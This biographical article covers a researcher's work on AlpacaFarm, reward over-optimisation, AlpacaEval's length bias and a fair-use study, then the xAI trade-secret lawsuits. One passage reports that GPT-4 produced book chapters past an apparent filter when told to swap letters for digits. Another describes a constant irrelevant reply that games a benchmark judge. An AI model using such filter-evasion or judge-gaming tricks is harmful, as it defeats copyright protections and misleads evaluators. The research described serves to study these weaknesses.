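| Quark | trains on the model's own highest-scoring answers | 35.6 | – |
| Reward conditioning | marks answers as good or bad, then requests good ones | 32.4 | – |
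| LLaMA 7B | none, and no fine-tuning | 11.3 | 6.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on examples accounted for most of the improvement, raising the win rate in human evaluation from 6.5% to 44.3%. PPO added 11 percentage points. Among methods that use preferences, those with a reward model mostly did better than those without one. The exceptions were Quark, which did poorly despite using a reward model, and DPO, which did well without one.

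PPO's lead over ChatGPT among human judges is weak evidence of the two models' relative quality, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and both human and simulated judges preferred longer answers. Preference training also made answers longer. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and picking the best of 16 raised the average to 570. Some of the gain in win rate may therefore come from length alone.

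The main test was whether the methods rank in the same order in both columns. Across all the systems with human results, the rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order, but these systems include very strong and very weak models that almost any judge would rank correctly. For the six models the team trained itself, the correlation was 0.94. The only disagreement was that people preferred the starting model to Alpaca, while the simulated annotators preferred Alpaca. Six is a small sample, and the team left Quark and reward conditioning out of the human test because they had done badly in simulation. The test could therefore have missed a method that people like and simulated annotators dislike.

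The tests also used only short, single-turn requests, one base model and feedback from 13 crowdworkers. Settings that worked well in simulation did not always work well on human data. For example, the best penalty weight β for PPO was 0.002 with simulated feedback and 0.02 with human feedback. AlpacaFarm can therefore help researchers choose a method, but they have to tune it again on human data.

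### Over-optimising the reward

A reward model only approximates its annotators' judgement. If training pushes the reward high enough, the language model starts to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Dubois and colleagues saw this clearly with human feedback: as PPO ran for longer, or as best-of-n chose among more answers, the reward kept rising, but the win rate rose and then fell. PPO did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, and best-of-n did best with about 16 answers.

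The noisy simulated annotators reproduced this rise and fall, but the single GPT-4 prompt did not. With GPT-4's feedback, win rates kept improving, and choosing among 1,024 answers looked much better than PPO, although people preferred PPO. A researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that it was safe to optimise for much longer. GPT-4's preferences were probably easier for a reward model to learn because they were more consistent. A single GPT-4 choice differed from GPT-4's own majority choice about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people.

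In further tests, most of the effect came from the random reversals, not the variety of annotators. The team tried reversing none, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the choices, and picked 25% because it was the lowest rate that caused over-optimisation. Because the team tuned the simulator to produce the effect, it did not predict the effect independently. The experiment does show that noise in the feedback can be enough to cause over-optimisation.

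When crowdworkers judged a PPO model trained on the noisy simulated feedback, it won 43% of the time, no better than the starting model. A model trained on feedback from the consistent GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and one trained on human feedback won 55%. A consistent annotator is therefore better for producing a model that people will use, although noisy annotators are better for studying training methods because they are more realistic.

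### AlpacaEval and its critics

The judging half of the project became a separate tool, AlpacaEval, with a public leaderboard. The AlpacaFarm paper's reference list lists Li first among AlpacaEval's eight authors. The tool uses almost the same 805 instructions as AlpacaFarm. For each instruction, it shows GPT-4 one answer from the model under test and one from a reference model, in random order, and records which GPT-4 chooses. The reference model was originally text-davinci-003. A second version uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the reference.

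The original judge, which cost about $14 per 1,000 comparisons, agreed with the crowdworkers' majority choice 69.2% of the time, while a single crowdworker did so 65.7% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer scored 62.2% on the same test, so much of the agreement between the judge and the crowdworkers could come from both favoring longer answers.

The developers had not corrected for length because people also preferred longer answers. That choice became harder to defend once model builders were competing for places on the leaderboard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that one GPT-4 model had a win rate of 22.9% when asked for concise answers and 64.3% when asked for detailed ones. Li was not an author of this paper.

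Their correction is a statistical model of the judge's choices. It estimates the probability of a win based on which model wrote the answer, how much longer the answer is than the reference answer, and how difficult the instruction is. The program fits these effects to the recorded choices, sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate. After this correction, the same change of prompt moved the GPT-4 model's win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Open models trained on preferences lost the most places, which is consistent with the suspicion that some of them had gained from the length bias.

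Correcting for length did not protect against deliberate cheating. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program giving the same irrelevant reply to every instruction could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, when the best verified model had 57.5%. A basic check of submissions could catch this trick, because the reply is obviously irrelevant to anyone who reads it, but Zheng and colleagues warned that a determined cheat could write subtler replies.

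AlpacaEval's documentation advises against using it for important decisions such as whether to release a model. It warns that judges may reward style over accuracy, that the instructions may not represent advanced uses, and that a win rate does not measure the risks a model poses. The length correction and the cheating result both date from 2024 and concern GPT-4 judges, so neither gives an error rate for the much stronger models now available. They show that a benchmark can have a high average correlation with human rankings and still have a weakness that developers can exploit.

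### Foundation models and fair use

Li also co-wrote *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether American copyright law protects companies that train models on other people's work. Peter Henderson and Li are the paper's listed contacts, and their co-authors are Dan Jurafsky, Hashimoto, Liang and Mark Lemley.

Fair use allows people to use copyrighted material without a licence in some circumstances. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. Henderson and colleagues argued that a model which only classifies text or recommends books probably qualifies, because it serves a quite different purpose from the books it was trained on. The legal risk is greater for a model that writes text, because fair use may not cover output that resembles a work in the training data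 and competes with it.

They found that models rarely continued random extracts from books with long copied passages, but could reproduce much more of some famous books. ChatGPT reproduced all of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* when given only the title and author. It also reproduced the first three pages of a Harry Potter novel. GPT-4 stopped after a few words of the same novel, possibly because of a filter, but when also told to swap certain letters for digits, it produced the first three and a half chapters.

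Filters that look for exact copying would miss other infringements too. A court had ruled that a *Star Trek* version of the Dr. Seuss book was not fair use, although on a scale from 0 to 1 the overlap between the two texts was only 0.04. The researchers discussed four kinds of technical protection:

- filtering the training data and the model's output
- tracing an output to the training examples that influenced it
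- differential privacy
- human feedback that penalises copying

Differential privacy protects song lyrics less well when a developer collects them from several websites and counts each copy as a separate example, as with repeated phone numbers. Human feedback can also reward copying, since an annotator who rates only obedience would give top marks to a model that recites a novel on request. The authors therefore proposed showing annotators the closest copyrighted text and asking whether the answer differs enough from it.

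None of these measures guarantees that a use is fair, because that also depends on factors such as the market for the product. The authors wanted the law to take good protections into account, for example through a safe harbour that shields a company from liability if it meets set conditions. They hoped courts would neither allow everything, since writers and artists could lose income, nor ban most training on unlicensed work, which would shift power to the few companies that already hold licences to large amounts of data.

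### Public statements on AI safety

Six authors made these proposals jointly, and they are not evidence of Li's personal views on regulation. The same applies to a 2023 paper listed in dblp, by Daniel Kang, Li and four others, on the misuse of language models through standard security attacks.

A brief search found no talk, post or interview in which Li alone discusses AI risk or governance. The closest match was a first-person 2023 biography on Meta's site, in which Li describes developing methods to make machine-learning systems "trustworthy and safe" and names privacy-preserving machine learning and secure computation as the focus at the time.

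## Work at xAI and the lawsuits after Li's resignation

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with a small founding team, drawn largely from other AI developers. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) names four of the founders: Christian Szegedy and Tony Wu, who had worked at Google; Greg Yang, who had worked at Microsoft; and Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at both Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Li was an early employee rather than a founder. According to xAI, Li started on about 26 February 2024 and was among the company's first 20 or so engineers. Some reports give the wrong year, including one by the news site SOFX that put the start in February 2023, five months before Musk announced the company.

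Before joining xAI, Li co-wrote the AlpacaFarm paper with Jimmy Ba, another founder of the company. There is no evidence that this led to the job.

### Work on Grok

Grok is xAI's language model and the chatbot that runs on it. Almost everything known about Li's work on it comes from xAI's court filings. xAI says Li was a member of its technical team, helped develop and train Grok, and had access to and responsibility for components across all of the company's technology. It also says it valued Li's contributions and wanted Li to stay. xAI had a reason to stress how much Li could see, because wide access makes the alleged taking of files more serious.

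xAI's complaint against Li does not specify which versions of Grok Li trained or which methods Li worked on. It therefore does not support the more specific claim that Li worked on reinforcement learning and post-training for Grok 4, xAI's newest model at the time. The nearest support comes from xAI's later suit against OpenAI. According to Konduparty (2026), xAI argued there that OpenAI was interested in Grok's development and in advanced training techniques. That is an allegation about what OpenAI wanted to know, and it leaves open what Li's own job was.

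### Resignation and xAI's suit

Li resigned from xAI on 28 July 2025 and last worked there on 1 August. xAI says that Li had accepted a job at OpenAI, starting on 19 August, before resigning. OpenAI says that it sent the offer on 28 July and that Li accepted by 1 August. Both accounts can be right only if Li received the offer, accepted it and resigned, all on 28 July. OpenAI later revoked the offer.

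On 28 August xAI sued Li in the federal court for the Northern District of California. It alleged that Li had taken confidential files on 25 July, three days before resigning, and had kept them. The title page of the complaint lists four claims:

- breach of contract, based on a confidentiality agreement that Li signed on joining and a certificate that Li signed on leaving
- misappropriation of trade secrets under a federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act
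- violation of a California law against taking computer data without permission
- fraud, because Li allegedly knew that the leaving certificate was false

Federal law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. xAI described the files only in general terms, as advanced AI technology with better features than ChatGPT. It said the files could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work, but gave no calculation to support this.

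xAI says that it discovered the matter on 11 August during a routine security review and wrote to Li the same day. Li and a lawyer then met the company's lawyers on 14 and 15 August. According to xAI, Li admitted at these meetings, and in a handwritten statement, to taking files and trying to hide it. On 18 August Li signed a document allowing experts to search his devices and accounts. xAI says that Li left out the password to an important account and did not disclose several others, and that Li's lawyer replied that Li did not remember them.

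The alleged admission could be strong evidence, but the public description of it comes from xAI, which attached the two signed agreements to its complaint but not the handwritten statement. xAI says in one passage that Li admitted to intentionally taking files, and in another that Li admitted to misappropriating trade secrets. The second is a legal conclusion that depends on whether the files met the definition of a trade secret.

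Li did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Government's request for comment, and no later public denial or formal answer to the complaint is known. In court, Li's lawyers focused on the risk of self-incrimination rather than on whether the allegations were true.

### The restraining order

xAI asked for a temporary restraining order, which preserves the situation until a court can hear both sides more fully. As Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports, Li's lawyer accepted at a hearing on 2 September that the court would issue an order, but objected that parts of it might force Li to provide evidence for a criminal case.

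Judge Rita Lin signed a modified version of xAI's draft that day. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Li had to:

- hand over personal devices and online accounts used since joining xAI, with their passwords, for up to 14 days, so that experts could find and delete the company's information
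- return any papers containing that information and state in writing where he had stored it
- avoid using, sharing or destroying it
- do no work on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that all its information was gone
- answer written questions under oath within seven days, and questions in person within ten

Until xAI gave that confirmation, Li also could not discuss generative AI with any competitor's employees, suppliers, consultants or customers. The restriction covered much of the field Li had worked in since 2021.

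Judge Lin found that the evidence met the legal test for a temporary order. To get one, a company normally has to show, among other things, that it is likely to win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. The order is therefore some evidence that xAI's case was serious. But the judge made this provisional decision five days after xAI sued, without a trial.

### Self-incrimination

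The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. A person can also rely on it in a civil case if an answer might help prosecutors. Handing over a device or listing accounts can count as giving evidence, because it may confirm that the device or accounts exist and that the person controls them.

In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden reports that Li's lawyers argued that obeying the order would amount to admitting that Li had possessed and moved the data. Li refused to answer many of xAI's questions on this ground. Judge Lin had already written that the bans on using the information and on working for competitors did not seem to raise this problem. On 9 September, the judge ruled that Li had to attend questioning and respond to xAI's requests, but could claim protection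 against self-incrimination question by question. The ruling also let xAI immediately start seeking evidence from other people and companies.

If Li stayed silent in the civil case, xAI could ask the court to infer that his answers would have been damaging, an inference that jurors in a criminal trial are not allowed to draw. Answering could give prosecutors evidence against him.

### The criminal investigation

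The FBI began its searches before xAI sued. Beck Reed Riden report, citing Li's own filings, that agents carried out search warrants on 27 August 2025 and seized phones, computers, notebooks and a flash drive. The authorities also told Li that he was the subject of a federal criminal investigation. The US Justice Department uses "subject" for someone whose conduct falls within an investigation and "target" for someone prosecutors are likely to charge.

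A criminal case would be harder to prove than xAI's civil one. Prosecutors would have to show beyond reasonable doubt that Li knowingly took a trade secret, intended to benefit someone other than its owner, and knew that the owner would be harmed. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison for each count. No criminal charge against Li was publicly known as of early December 2026.

### xAI's suit against OpenAI

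xAI opened a second case on 24 September 2025, according to OpenAI's law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025). This time it sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting xAI's employees to obtain the company's secrets. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI in quick succession, nearly all of them for OpenAI. xAI accused Li and one other engineer of taking source code. It also accused OpenAI of unfair competition and of interfering with its relationships with employees.

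The allegations about Li relied heavily on timing. xAI said that Li had included confidential information in an interview presentation on 13 July, and that an OpenAI recruiter had sent Li a link to an online folder on 24 July, the day before Li allegedly took the files.

OpenAI denied that the presentation had taken place. It said that the folder contained standard documents about pay and benefits, and that Li had no permission to add files to it. OpenAI also said that it never asked Li for source code, and that he never sent it any or told the company he had taken any. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) added that Li had never been an employee, so OpenAI could not be responsible as an employer for his conduct. OpenAI also accused xAI of suing to frighten xAI's staff out of leaving. xAI responded with an amended complaint in October.

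### The first dismissal

Judge Lin dismissed xAI's case on 24 February 2026. To rule on the motion to dismiss, the judge assumed that xAI's allegations were true and decided only whether they amounted to a valid claim. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and instead points to eight people who had left at around the same time.

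xAI had argued that OpenAI encouraged the taking of files. Judge Lin accepted that Li and the other engineer had both been in touch with the same recruiter through an encrypted messaging app, but found that this was not enough to support the accusation. According to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, xAI's lawyers replied that they could not get evidence of encouragement until discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over relevant documents.

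xAI also had not alleged that its former employees used stolen secrets in their work at OpenAI. Li could not have done so, because Li never started there. Beck Reed Riden point out that xAI had weakened its own argument by obtaining the restraining order that kept Li from taking the job.

Judge Lin also wrote that other companies might otherwise become liable whenever they hired someone who had improperly taken files from a previous job, even if nobody used the files, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). California law rejects the argument that employees who know a company's secrets will inevitably use them in a similar job elsewhere.

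This standard is difficult for an AI company to meet. Outsiders cannot see the code that a competitor uses to train its models, and even the developers cannot fully explain how a finished model works. Beck Reed Riden compares the case with a 2019 dispute between two self-driving car companies, WeRide and AllRide. An expert in that dispute said that AllRide could not have independently developed the abilities it demonstrated ten weeks after a WeRide employee left. The court accepted this as evidence that AllRide had used WeRide's code. A sudden advance like AllRide's would be harder to identify among AI companies, because they all release new capabilities frequently.

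Judge Lin gave xAI until 17 March to amend its complaint again. The judge refused xAI's request for a six-month pause to investigate, saying that the company should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

### The second dismissal

The new complaint focused on Li. xAI alleged that Li had disclosed confidential information while discussing the job with OpenAI, and that OpenAI had encouraged this by asking about past work. Judge Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), the judge considered it routine to ask candidates about past projects and work out where they would fit. If such questions counted as encouraging theft, employers could be sued for asking almost anyone about a previous job.

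xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed anything confidential, as Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. At most, xAI had described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under the federal law. Judge Lin said that further attempts would be "futile" and did not allow xAI to amend the complaint again.

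### The appeal and OpenAI's legal fees

By this time Musk had merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX. It took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to KQED (2026). On 13 July xAI gave notice that it would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Hours later OpenAI asked Judge Lin to order xAI to pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

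The Defend Trade Secrets Act allows a court to award OpenAI legal fees if xAI brought its claim in bad faith, but xAI's two losses alone do not entitle OpenAI to them. Most courts require proof that the claim had no reasonable basis and that the company had an improper motive, and they rarely award fees. The July filings are the last confirmed events in the case. No decision on the appeal or the fees was known as of early December 2026.

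### The separate case against Li

The dismissals concern OpenAI's conduct, so they do not decide xAI's claims against Li. To win its contract claims, xAI would have to show that Li broke the agreements, whether or not a competitor received anything. The trade secret claim does not depend on OpenAI's involvement either, because improperly acquiring a secret can be enough even if nobody uses it. But xAI would still have to prove that the files contained trade secrets and that Li acquired them improperly, even though his job allowed him to see confidential information.

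In the February ruling, Judge Lin wrote as though Li had taken source code because a judge assumes at that stage that the alleged facts are true. This was not a finding against Li. The judge also wrote that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees", but did not decide whether those claims were true.

The last confirmed ruling in the case against Li, on self-incrimination, came on 9 September 2025. The restraining order was due to expire on 7 October, but the parties could agree to extend it. The court later scheduled a hearing for 2 December on a preliminary injunction, which would restrict Li until the end of the case. The outcome of that hearing is unclear, and no report of an injunction, a settlement or a final judgment had come to light a year later.
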